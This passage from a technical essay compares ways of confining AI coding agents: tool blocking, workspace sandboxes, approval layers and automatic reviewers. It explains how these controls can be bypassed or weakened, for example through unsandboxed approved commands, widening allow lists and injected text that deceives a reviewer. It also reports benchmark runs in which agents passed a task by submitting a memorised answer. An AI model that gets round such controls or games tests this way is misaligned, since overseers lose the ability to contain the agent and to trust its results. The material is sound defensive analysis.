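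A credential that grants access only to the development database gives stronger protection. It should not grant access to backups either. Masking does not replace a narrow credential, because commands can still use a masked token to do anything it permits on an allowed host.

When a service can't issue credentials narrow enough for the task, a proxy can add the missing limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that holds the user's GitHub token for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Before forwarding a push, the proxy checks its content, for example whether it goes to the configured branch.

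Codex can also require approval for connector calls, and OpenAI states that it always does so if the tool's description marks the tool as destructive. Codex can't apply this rule to a destructive tool that lacks the mark, so the protection depends on whoever wrote the description.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox encloses only shell commands, so the agent's other tools can have effects outside the workspace even if the sandbox works perfectly.

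Anthropic lists what runs outside Claude Code's sandbox. The built-in tools for files and web pages follow permission rules instead, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the fetch tool. Hooks, local connector servers and several helper programs, such as the one that produces the status line, run with the user's full access.

The sandbox prevents shell commands from changing Claude Code's settings, but the edit tool relies on the permission system, which normally requires the user's approval first. Anthropic states that when Claude Code runs in the mode that skips approval prompts, it also skips them for writes to `.git` and `.claude`. The edit tool could then change files that the sandbox protects from shell commands.

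Screen control, in which the agent opens applications and operates them through the display, has the widest reach. The agent works on the user's real desktop, and the main check is a prompt asking the user to approve each application. Once the user has approved an email program, the shell sandbox's file and network limits don't restrict what the agent does with it.

An operator can close these gaps one at a time, with a path rule for the read tool, a domain rule for the fetch tool and so on. It is easy to miss one, and permission rules don't restrict what a hook or local server does once it has started. The alternative is to move the whole harness into a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. A container has the following effects:

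| Tool or process | Reach with only the shell sandboxed | Reach with the whole harness in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | any file the account can open, subject to permission rules | files in the container and any mounted directories |
| Fetch tool | any address that permission rules allow | addresses that the container's network rules also allow |
| Hooks and local connector servers | everything the account can reach | the container's files and network |
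| Remote connector servers | records that the stored credential opens | the same records |

Screen control benefits most from a virtual machine with its own desktop. An agent running there would see and operate that desktop instead of the user's, but it could still use any account logged in on the virtual machine.

Anthropic does not consider a sandboxed shell enough on its own for fully unattended work. It tells users to always isolate the whole harness in sessions that skip approval prompts. NVIDIA also recommends isolating the entire development environment and everything it starts, preferably in a virtual machine.

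Enclosing the harness restores *R* ⊆ *X* for local tools but doesn't make *X* safer. The agent can still damage a project that the operator has mounted with write access. Hu and colleagues ran every SABER task inside a container, and harm rates were still high.

Disclosure also remains possible, because a harness that uses a hosted model needs a network connection. Claude Code in the sandbox runtime has to reach its model provider, and sessions that use an ordinary login also need Anthropic's sign-in servers. Even when isolated, Claude Code sends the provider the same data, including the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads. The operator has to trust the provider with this data, just as Lampson's customer had to trust the operating system.

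A container also has no effect on remote connectors, because the server that acts on the outside service runs elsewhere. Blocking the connection would disable the connector, while a narrower credential would leave it usable.

A container does not make the agent's files safe to run outside it. Files the agent writes to a mounted project directory appear on the host immediately, and the developer's own tools may load them there. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review every path they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

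## Both models applied to the same tools

The project directory example allows a direct comparison of tool-level blocking and workspace scoping, because the agent can start from the same five tools each time: the read tool, the edit tool, the shell, the fetch tool and the issue-tracker connector. Suppose the operator is choosing between five set-ups:

- Edit and fetch denied: the agent keeps the read tool, the shell and the connector.
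- Two tools: the operator also denies the shell, which leaves the read tool and the connector.
- Writes scoped: the agent keeps all five tools but can write only in the project directory.
- Offline workspace: the agent keeps all five tools but can read and write only in the project directory, apart from the compilers and libraries that programs have to read. The shell and the fetch tool have no network access.
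- Offline workspace, no connector: the operator also denies the connector.

The table below applies these set-ups to seven harms. The results come from reasoning about what each tool can reach, and nobody has measured them. "Closed" means no remaining tool or combination of tools can cause the harm. If a harm is open, the cell names the tools that can cause it.

| Harm | Edit and fetch denied | Two tools | Writes scoped | Offline workspace | Offline workspace, no connector |
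|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file outside the workspace | open: shell | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Reading the private key | open: read, shell | open: read | open: read, shell | closed | closed |
| Sending source code to an outsider | open: shell, connector | open: connector | open: shell, fetch, connector | open: connector | closed |
| Deleting uncommitted work | open: shell | closed | open: edit, shell | open: edit, shell | open: edit, shell |
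| Altering the build script | open: shell | closed | open: edit, shell | open: edit, shell | open: edit, shell |
| Changing an issue-tracker record | open: connector | open: connector | open: connector | open: connector | closed |
| Deleting the production database with the token | open: shell | closed | open: shell | closed | closed |
| Harms closed | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

### Assumptions behind the table

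The workspace results assume that the boundary covers the read and edit tools as well as the shell. OpenAI's sandbox for Codex covers both the built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and the University of Vermont says the most common mistake is assuming that it restricts everything Claude reads. *Ring-0 by Default*, a 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems, found that to limit the paths a file tool may use, Gemini checks the path in the tool's own code, Codex relies on a kernel sandbox, and Claude relies on an approval prompt.

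If the file tools ran outside the boundary, the edit tool could overwrite the file outside the workspace and the read tool could open the private key. The offline workspace would then prevent only one harm, the deletion of the database.

The table also applies only if any agent started by the first one inherits its limits. In Claude Code, subagents use the sandbox configuration of the session that started them. But a background session runs in its own process, and Anthropic states that the session's commands run in a sandbox only if its own settings turn one on.

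The remaining assumptions are:

- No command leaves the sandbox. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside it, and in the mode that skips approval prompts it does so without asking. Operators can turn these retries off.
- The tools do only what their descriptions state, and no remaining tool calls a blocked one. *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, a formal study of agents whose tools can change, includes a case in which the coding agent Pi calls a tool that its model can't call directly. An operator therefore has to check such internal calls, as *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) does by modelling them separately.
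- The issue tracker's credential is on a remote server that the laptop can't read, and the database accepts only direct connections that present the token.
- No automatic process acts on the text of an issue.
- The harness, the operating system and the sandbox work as designed.
- The company that hosts the model does not count as an outsider.

The table covers only what the agent and its processes do during the session. A stranger who found the database token in an issue comment could still delete the database. A developer who later ran an altered build script in an ordinary terminal could cause any of the seven harms that the developer's account permits.

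### How the set-ups produce these results

Denying the edit and fetch tools closes nothing because the shell can cause six of the harms and the connector can cause the seventh.

The database is at risk in this set-up even if none of the software has a flaw. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that legitimately needs a shell and has credentials in its environment. Every shell command can use those credentials, including one the agent runs because of instructions in a project file. The token in the project directory is just as exposed.

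Denying the agent the shell as well protects the file outside the workspace, the uncommitted work, the build script and the database, because the agent can no longer write local files or open connections of its own choosing. It can still read the private key, change issues and send out source code through the connector.

If only writes are restricted to the workspace, the agent can't overwrite the outside file, but the limit doesn't prevent it from reading the key, sending the source code or deleting a remote database, because none of these actions writes to the laptop's disk. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* similarly warns that, with every form of isolation it offers, data can leak if the sandbox permits outbound traffic, and the agent can modify the code if the sandbox includes a writable project.

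OpenAI's default mode for Codex allows wide read access but no network access, so it falls between this set-up and the offline workspace. With the same five tools, and the fetch tool also offline, that default would prevent the harms to the outside file and the database, but the private key would still be readable.

The offline workspace protects the key because no tool can open files outside the project. The token is still readable, but the network limit protects the database. The source code can still leave through the connector, which sends text to a remote server outside the boundary. An operator who checked only the shell's network setting could easily miss this.

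Denying the connector removes the last way for the source code to get out and also protects the issues. The two harms that remain possible involve files the agent is allowed to write. The agent can cause these harms without crossing any boundary, and they are the kind of damage Hu and colleagues measured in SABER.

The totals in the table don't rank the set-ups, because the same harm matters more to some teams than to others and the totals depend on which harms are listed. A team that keeps its work on a server might not mind losing uncommitted changes but could be badly harmed by a leaked key. Listing more private files would favour the workspace set-ups, and listing more project files that the agent could damage would favour the two-tool set-up.

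### Neither model includes the other

Tool-level blocking would include workspace scoping if an operator could reproduce every workspace limit by blocking tools. Workspace scoping would include tool-level blocking if the reverse were true. The two-tool set-up and the offline workspace already suggest that neither holds. Let *R*<sub>two</sub> and *R*<sub>off</sub> be the agent's reachable effects in these two set-ups. From the table,

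(read, private key) ∈ *R*<sub>two</sub> but (read, private key) ∉ *R*<sub>off</sub>,

(change, build script) ∈ *R*<sub>off</sub> but (change, build script) ∉ *R*<sub>two</sub>.

So each set-up prevents something that the other allows. This alone proves only that these two set-ups differ. Another tool block might still reproduce the effect of the offline workspace, or another workspace might reproduce the effect of a tool block.

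No combination of blocked tools can reproduce the restrictions of the offline workspace, which lets the agent change the build script but not a file outside the project. Of the five tools, only the edit tool and the shell can change the build script, and without a limit on paths, each can also change the outside file. The operator therefore has to allow changes to both files or to neither. A custom edit tool that worked only in the project directory would solve the problem, but only by including a workspace limit.

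A workspace can sometimes reproduce a tool restriction, because an operator can set different limits for reading and writing. A workspace with no writable files and unlimited reading protects local files exactly as the two-tool set-up does. Codex's read-only mode works roughly like this. It limits actions, since it forbids writing to any file, but an operator can express it with the sets *W* and *V* that define a workspace.

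Suppose the connector offers one tool for reading issues and another for closing them. An operator can block the second tool and keep the first. A workspace boundary can't separate them, because both send their requests to the same server. The agent can use either both tools or neither, whatever the operator chooses for *W*, *V* and the permitted destinations *N*. So each kind of restriction can set some limits that the other can't.

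The formal models in *Reconfigurable Action Theories* reflect the same difference. To disable one of Pi's tools, called "echo", the model sets a variable to false and applies the rule

nonexecutable *echo* if ¬*echoEnabled*.

The tool stays registered, but the agent can't call it until someone sets the variable back to true. The rule refers only to an action, not to any file. Pi's planning mode, which allows reading and searching but rejects file changes, has a separate model.

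### A limit that neither model can express

Some operators need a limit that depends on which program is acting. Neither model can express such a limit, because both describe an effect only as an action on an object.

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's source files contain unpublished or licensed models, whose text must not reach the language model or leave the machine, but the compiler has to read these files to build the program. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account, so rules based on accounts, commands or paths can't allow the compiler to read the files while blocking the agent.

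Roy listed fifteen ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and worked out which mechanisms would stop each one:

| What covers the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Both permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| Only the sandbox | 7 |
| Only permission rules | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The built-in read tool, which runs outside Claude Code's sandbox, is the only route that permission rules alone cover. The five uncovered routes go through programs the set-up already permits: the compiler, the build system, the version-control program, a hook and a connector server.

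This classification covers one configuration and gives little indication of how often a leak would occur. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, both of which Claude Code refused, and reasoned about the rest from the documentation and the shell's behaviour. Nobody else checked the classification. Even so, it gives operators reason not to assume that a refusal on one route protects the file on all of them.

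An administrator could enforce Roy's rule with type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain described in 1985. It assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. Linux supports this through SELinux, but an ordinary user can't load the required policy into the kernel. The administrator would also need a program that limits what the compiler returns, because the compiler's output can contain lines from the files it reads.

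An ordinary user can instead give the protected files to a second account and let the agent request builds from that account. Compiler errors may still quote protected lines, so someone has to filter them. If the filter removes the errors altogether, the agent can no longer use them to correct its code, which is what Roy wanted an agent for. The method works best for protected files that rarely change and that the agent never has to edit.

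### Is workspace scoping stronger?

One could consider workspace scoping the stronger model because it covers commands that nobody foresaw, works below the level of the harness, and needs fewer rules. Each reason is partly right, but some of these advantages come from operating-system sandboxes and would exist without a workspace.

#### Covering unforeseen commands

Anthropic explains that the operating system enforces its sandbox on the running process, whatever command the model chose, even if that command does more than its name suggests. For example, only the sandbox covered seven of the routes in Roy's list. The permission rules missed them because the text of the command didn't match, while the sandbox checks the file a process tries to open.

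To see where this advantage comes from, suppose a package that the build script downloads tries to overwrite a file outside the project. The table shows what happens under four limits if the agent is allowed to start the build:

| | Checked by the harness | Enforced by the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | denying the edit tool doesn't stop the package | making every file read-only stops it |
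| Limit on objects | a path check in the edit tool doesn't stop the package | limiting writes to the project stops it |

Both operating-system limits stop the package and both harness limits fail, so coverage depends on what enforces the limit. Restricting objects has a different advantage, which is that it lets the build finish. The build can't save its output if every file is read-only, but it can if only the files outside the project are read-only.

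The available measurements also concern enforcement. In a November 2026 preprint, Li found that the command checkers of eight products each allowed 9 to 47 of 55 tests with prohibited effects. One product's read-only sandbox, run by itself, let none of the tests make a lasting file change. Li didn't test reading files outside the workspace. Because a read-only sandbox restricts writes to all files, this result is evidence for operating-system enforcement, but not specifically for workspaces.

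A sandbox restricts even commands the operator didn't foresee, but this matters only if the agent can run commands. If the operator removes the shell and every other tool that runs code, there are no commands to foresee. Covering unforeseen commands is therefore a good reason to choose a sandbox over rules that filter shell commands, but it doesn't show that a sandbox is better than having no shell.

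#### Enforcement below the harness

A workspace limit can operate within the harness or below it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compares their sandboxes as of July 2026. Gemini CLI can use operating-system sandboxes on Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code has one that users must turn on, and Pi has none by default but supports add-ons that provide one. OpenCode relies on permission rules and on parsing the text of commands. Its code uses the word "sandbox" for separate git working directories, which don't confine a process.

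The operating system can also enforce limits unrelated to a workspace. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents in an environment that uses operating system features to restrict the network, files and privileges. The agent runs under an ordinary user account, so it cannot take administrative actions that affect the whole machine. All network traffic must go through a proxy with a list of permitted domains, and a firewall rejects attempts to bypass the proxy, including those by child processes.

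*Permission Denied* also checks its limits before each run. One set of probes confirms that the environment blocks forbidden operations, a second tries to get around the limits, and a third confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the environment and start again. An operator who relies on a sandbox could do the same, since an inactive sandbox gives no protection even with a well-written policy.

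The difference between restricting objects and enforcing the restriction is especially clear in Commey's system, where a broker determines which objects the agent may use and a kernel sandbox around the agent forces every request through the broker. Without the sandbox, the agent could bypass the broker.

Enforcement at a lower level is still useful because it can keep working when the harness has a fault, and it covers processes that the harness doesn't monitor. A tool block in the harness works only if the harness works correctly. But the harness is at less risk if the agent can't run code on the same machine, because an attacker then has to exploit the harness through text alone.

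#### The number of rules

Roy's experience supports the claim that path limits need fewer rules than lists of forbidden commands. Over five weeks, Roy maintained a deny list to protect just two paths. In four revisions it grew from 14 rules to 586:

| Revision | Rules after the revision | New command names |
|---|---|---|
| First | 488 | 118 |
| Second | 540 | 13 |
| Third | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth | 586 | 0 |

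The last revision added 30 rules because the list blocked 15 commands on the protected directory but not on the protected file. The list's language couldn't require the same protection for both paths. If each rule combines one command with one path, protecting *k* paths from *m* commands takes at least *mk* rules. A sandbox needs only *k* rules, and it also covers commands that no one has listed.

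This saving comes from restricting objects, which lets the operator write one rule for each path, and from operating-system enforcement, which applies that rule to every program. A path rule in the harness would be just as short but would cover only the tools the harness checks.

A useful workspace may still need many rules. Commey's default policy contains 26 rules for paths inside the workspace, because some files there hold credentials and others run later outside the sandbox. It also has rules for programs and network addresses. The agent can access any path in the workspace that matches no rule, so the path rules are themselves a deny list and can go out of date.

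The comparison also changes if the alternative is an allow list of tools, because the two-tool set-up takes only two entries, fewer than any workspace policy described here. Lists get long when an operator keeps a shell and tries to name everything the shell must not do. Allow lists for parts of a shell can also be long. Li's ShellPlan, for example, has to specify which options each permitted program accepts.

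For all three reasons, an operating-system sandbox is a stronger control than a list of forbidden commands. These reasons don't make workspace scoping stronger than removing the shell, and a sandbox doesn't protect files the agent is allowed to change or records on a service.

### The case for a short allow list without a shell

For an agent that only has to read a project and comment on it, the two-tool set-up protects the uncommitted work and the build script, which no workspace can do while the agent can write to it. The set-up also doesn't need a sandbox, so it works the same way where the harness has none, as with Claude Code on native Windows.

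Restricting an agent by tool protects local files even after the session, because an agent without a shell or an edit tool leaves no altered files for the developer to run. The agent can still write misleading text in an issue, and a person or another agent may act on it.

A short allow list is easier to check. Two tools form only one pair, so the operator can consider every combination. The agent in Takashita's inventory had 143 tools, which form 10,153 pairs, not counting larger combinations. Roy similarly argues that an auditor can check a whole type enforcement policy by reading its table, because the table is finite and any access it omits is denied, whereas a long list of forbidden commands permits everything it omits.

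Removing the shell also makes path rules in the harness more dependable. In the two-tool set-up, the agent can open local files only through the read tool, so a rule that stops this tool from opening the private key blocks all access to the key, as long as the check follows links to the real file. With this rule, the set-up would prevent five harms, as many as the offline workspace without a connector. Only the allow list would protect the uncommitted work and the build script, while only the workspace would protect the source code and the issues.

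The main argument against such a list is that it prevents a lot of useful work. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Is Bash All You Need?*, using two collections of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with four online services and simulated colleagues. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The researchers gave the same models either a fixed catalogue of tools or only a shell. In a third version, the model could write programs, but these ran in a restricted environment and could do nothing except call the catalogue's tools.

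| Tasks | Model | Fixed tools | Programs that call the fixed tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The scores give credit for partly completed tasks. Agents with only a shell outscored agents with a fixed catalogue of tools in every comparison, by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 points on APEX-Agents. The disadvantage of a fixed catalogue varies a great deal with the work. Giving agents the catalogue as well as the shell didn't detectably improve their scores.

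The gap on TheAgentCompany partly depends on the catalogue. The benchmark had no suitable set of tools, so the researchers wrote 60, and a better set might have raised the scores. The catalogue was also much larger than the two-tool list, and an agent limited to those two tools couldn't have completed tasks that involve creating or editing files.

The version with restricted programs matters for security because it shows that an agent can write and run code without a shell. The programs can call only the listed tools, so they can't do anything those tools don't already allow, but they let the model repeat and combine calls more efficiently. On average across each set of tasks, this version used fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools. Its scores were similar, except that Opus 4.8 scored higher with it on TheAgentCompany.

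Mak and colleagues recommend a shell if the operator can isolate the code it runs, and restricted programs if security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue. They measured performance and cost but did not test whether either arrangement prevented harm. The isolation can't always be as strict as in the offline workspace. Agents on TheAgentCompany had to use its online services, and agents with only a shell had to reach them through it. Cutting off the shell's network access would have protected those services but prevented much of the work.

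## Combining the two, and what each costs

Tool-level blocking and workspace scoping can each set limits that the other can't, so an operator may want both. Suppose the operator permits only the calls in *C* and confines the agent to the effects in *X*. If both limits stay in force, the agent can bring about only effects in

*R*(*C*) ∩ *X*.

An agent under both workspace and tool limits should be able to do only what both allow. In practice, adding a limit sometimes reduces protection, because passing one check can turn off another.

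### How products arrange the layers

OpenClaw separates three decisions. In OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, they are:

- **Sandbox:** whether tools run in a sandbox or directly on the host machine.
- **Tool policy:** which tools the agent can call.
- **Elevated mode:** whether shell commands may leave the sandbox.

The tool policy matches tools by name, so denying the write and edit tools doesn't stop the shell from changing files. OpenClaw therefore advises operators who want a read-only agent to deny the shell too, or to make the files read-only in the sandbox. Elevated mode gives the agent no new tools, so it can't bring back a shell that the tool policy denies.

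OpenClaw can sandbox every session, none, or all except the main one. With the last setting, the same agent is sandboxed in a group chat but not in its main session. A diagnostic command prints the settings that apply to a given session.

Codex has a sandbox and a separate approval policy. When the policy requires approval, a user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI (2026).

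*Harness Engineering*, the source-code study of eleven agents, shows how common each arrangement is:

| Arrangement | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code (if the user turns it on) |
| Choice of containers or other environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| No built-in sandbox | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Pi, Aider, OpenClaw |

The three agents with an operating-system sandbox also have permission rules and approval prompts. In Codex and Claude Code, fixed rules apply first, then a reviewing model, and finally a person or the sandbox.

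In the second group, protection depends on the environment the operator picks. Hermes can run commands in a container or directly on the user's machine, where it relies on rules. Twelve of those rules block catastrophic commands even if the user has turned approvals off.

Most agents in the third group rely on rules or confirmation prompts. Pi has neither by default, and its documentation argues that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

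These counts cover eleven selected products and don't show how many people use each arrangement. The researchers read source code without running the agents, and for Claude Code they used an unofficial copy from March 2026. Their entry for OpenClaw conflicts with OpenClaw's current documentation, which describes the sandbox discussed above.

### How one layer can weaken another

#### Commands that skip approval because they are sandboxed

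When Claude Code skips the prompts for sandboxed commands, the user loses a chance to stop the agent from deleting uncommitted work, which the sandbox doesn't protect.

Hermes makes a similar trade. It skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs in a container, but *Harness Engineering* found that the checks return if the operator mounts a host directory. A command can then damage files that outlast the container.

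A sandbox should replace approval only for actions whose harms it prevents. For other consequential actions, the operator can turn off automatic approval or write deny rules, which apply whether or not a command is sandboxed.

#### Approved runs outside the sandbox

Some products let an approved command run with no sandbox at all. If *E* is the set of calls that may do so, the reachable effects grow to

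(*R*(*C*) ∩ *X*) ∪ *R*(*E*).

Here *R*(*E*) includes whatever those calls can do with files the agent wrote beforehand. Permission to run a command that lists code changes awaiting review adds little to *R*(*E*), while permission to run any Python program adds almost everything the user's account can do, because the agent can write the program first.

Codex's command rules can undo the protection of its sandbox. OpenAI uses these rules internally to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, often remove the boundary, and recommends narrow ones, such as one allowing the command that runs a project's tests. Even that rule can be too broad, because an agent that can edit the tests could put its own code in them and run it with the user's full access.

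In OpenClaw, one form of elevated mode also skips approval for the rest of the session, so a single setting removes two layers of protection. An operator can disable elevated mode or allow it only for certain senders. For a firmer limit, the operator can set `sandbox: "required"` on a user's role, which makes OpenClaw reject elevated commands in sessions that user creates.

As a general rule, approving a command should not by itself remove the sandbox. The approval should allow only the additional effects the command needs. For example, when a user allows network access to a new domain in Claude Code, the command stays in the sandbox. In Codex, an operator can make a directory writable if the agent often needs to write there, which avoids repeated requests to leave the sandbox.

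An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. OpenClaw ties each one to the exact command, the working directory, the environment and the contents of the files the command names. It refuses to run the command if any of these has changed and, by default, if nobody is available to approve it. In the project directory example, checking for changes would catch a build script the agent altered after the developer approved it. It wouldn't cover a package the script downloads later, because the command doesn't name the package.

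#### A sandbox that fails to start

If Claude Code is skipping approval prompts and its sandbox can't start, the agent by default runs without either protection. Organisations can prevent this by requiring the sandbox for Claude Code to run. OpenClaw's "required" role setting likewise blocks execution when the sandbox isn't available.

A sandbox also gives no protection if a user turns it off. At OpenAI, administrators prevent this by limiting Codex to its read-only and workspace-write modes with the `allowed_sandbox_modes` setting, which users can't override.

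#### Lists that widen when settings merge

Suppose several settings files each contain an allow list. If the harness joins the lists, it permits

*P*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *P*<sub>*n*</sub>,

and any one file can widen the result, as with Claude Code's allow rules unless an organisation accepts only its managed ones. A safer method is to permit only the calls that every list allows:

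*P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>*n*</sub>.

In a sandboxed OpenClaw session, both the general tool policy and the sandbox's own policy must allow a connector tool. If an operator forgets to allow the tool in one of them, it disappears from the session, which is inconvenient but safe. Codex instead lets administrators set requirements that restrict the values users and projects may set.

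The list of directories an agent can access can also grow. When an OpenClaw operator mounts an extra host directory in the sandbox, the agent can write to it unless the operator marks it read-only. The workspace access setting doesn't apply to these mounts, so the agent may be able to write to one even when its workspace is read-only.

Approvals can also build up. According to *Harness Engineering*, Mistral Vibe remembers "always allow" decisions in later sessions. OpenCode limits what such a decision covers. If a user always allows a git commit, for example, OpenCode permits later commits but not every git command.

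### Approval fatigue and automatic review

Approving actions takes the user's time, and people who face many prompts may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". A sandbox reduces the number of prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut them by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

This figure comes from the company itself, which didn't give details of the users, tasks or period it covers. We would also expect a large reduction, since the sandbox lets commands run without asking the user. The figure doesn't show whether users examined the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether the agent did more damage inside the workspace.

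OpenAI's account of its internal Codex set-up shows how a company can combine the layers:

| Layer | OpenAI's setting |
|---|---|
| Files | Codex can write in the user's `~/development` directory |
| Network | a proxy allows expected domains, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest |
| Web search | results come only from OpenAI's cache |
| Commands | rules allow some, and can block others or require approval |
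| Credentials | Codex's own logins are in the operating system's secure store |
| Logs | Codex records prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions |

The writable directory covers much more than a single project. If a developer keeps all their work there, an agent fixing one project could damage the others without crossing the boundary. The command rules also let Codex inspect, without approval, services on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. These commands are meant only to read, but the logs they return may contain confidential data, which then reaches the model.

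OpenAI uses the logs to investigate alerts. If a security tool reports that Codex started an unusual process, staff can check the logs to see what the user had asked for. This helps them understand an incident but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI gives no figures for prompts, mistakes or incidents under this configuration.

OpenAI also replaces many human approvals with automatic review. When Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a second agent receives the proposed action and a short record of the session. It can approve actions that are low-risk or that the user has clearly authorised. Its policy is to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security settings and causing irreversible damage.

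After a refusal, Codex instructs the main agent not to try to get the same result another way. It stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can authorise one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

OpenAI describes automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because turning it on does not change the sandbox's limits. But the reviewer can still approve a command that runs with wider access, and OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer can make mistakes and gives no deterministic guarantee. The reviewer reads a record that includes tool outputs, so injected text that deceived the main agent may reach the reviewer too.

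The reviewer also sees only requests to cross a boundary or use a tool that needs approval, so it would not examine a command that deletes uncommitted work inside the workspace. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, measured how operating-system limits affect an agent's work. The researchers tested twelve models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model attempted each task three times at three levels of restriction:

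- **No restrictions.** The agent has an administrator account, with open network and file access.
- **Ordinary account.** The agent loses its administrator rights, but network access stays open.
- **All limits.** The agent also has a list of 205 permitted domains, can write only in certain working, temporary and cache directories, and has no way to regain administrator rights.

The researchers confirmed that the limits worked before starting each restricted run. They didn't tell the agents about the limits, which appeared as ordinary errors.

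| Model | No restrictions | Ordinary account | All limits | Rise in cost, none to all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
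| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |

Every model completed fewer tasks and cost more under the full set of limits. Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss, lowering the average success rate from 73.7% to 61.4%. The remaining limits lowered it only to 59.4%. An agent on a developer's laptop often runs under an ordinary account already, so adding file and network limits there might lower the success rate much less than the full drop suggests.

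The two-point difference is a rough estimate. Four models scored slightly higher with all limits than with an ordinary account, probably by chance, since each model attempted each task only three times. The models also ran in different harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 30% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's safety filters.

Seven tasks became impossible under the full limits. Six required writing to a protected location, and one needed a dataset from a site that wasn't on the list of allowed sites. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, measured after the researchers corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions.

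The loss was also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the limits. On the 50 tasks where it did, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An operator can make a similar check by running a project's usual build and test commands inside the sandbox before giving the project to an agent.

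Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. About 59% of the additional failures came from running out of time and 37% from wrong solutions. In 200 restricted runs of two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent found another way to get what it needed, for example by building software it couldn't install. An operator may therefore need to allow more time and money.

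Some apparent successes were also misleading. In 13 runs of the task whose dataset was unavailable, the agent passed by submitting the exact expected number. The researchers suspect, but couldn't confirm, that the model had memorised the answer.

*Permission Denied* has no policy compliance score for each model. The operating system enforced the limits, so compliance didn't depend on the model's choices. The researchers instead counted blocked actions across all models. Under the full limits, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete logs had at least one:

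| Type of limit | Runs with a blocked action |
|---|---|
| Network | 500 |
| Administrator rights | 283 |
| Files | 158 |

Some runs hit more than one type of block. Runs with at least one blocked network request averaged 10.5 such requests, but this doesn't show that models deliberately kept trying, because package installers often retry automatically.

The evaluation measures the drawbacks of the limits, not how much harm the limits prevent. The agents could read every file their account had access to, so the results don't show the drawbacks of hiding private files.

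### A configuration for the project directory

Suppose a developer wants the agent to fix a bug described in the issue tracker, run the tests, and then comment on the issue. The developer can build the configuration in four steps.

**1. Limiting file and network access.** The developer clones the project, makes sure the clone doesn't contain the database token, and puts the whole harness in a container with only that clone mounted from the laptop. The read tool, the edit tool and the shell then have the same file limits, and none can reach the private key. A clone also leaves out uncommitted work, so the agent can't delete it. If the fix depends on that work, the developer has to commit it before cloning.

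Before the session, the developer downloads the project's packages inside the container, with only the package server reachable. The developer then limits the network to the model provider and the connector's server, so the build script has to use the downloaded packages. If one of them is malicious, it can't steal a private key or database token because the container holds neither.

**2. Deny tools the task doesn't need.** The developer removes the fetch tool and every connector except the issue tracker. The agent keeps the tracker's tools for reading issues and adding comments, but not those for creating, changing or closing issues. If the tracker offers a credential limited to the same actions, the connector should use it. If the developer is willing to paste in the issue and post the comment by hand, they can remove this connector too.

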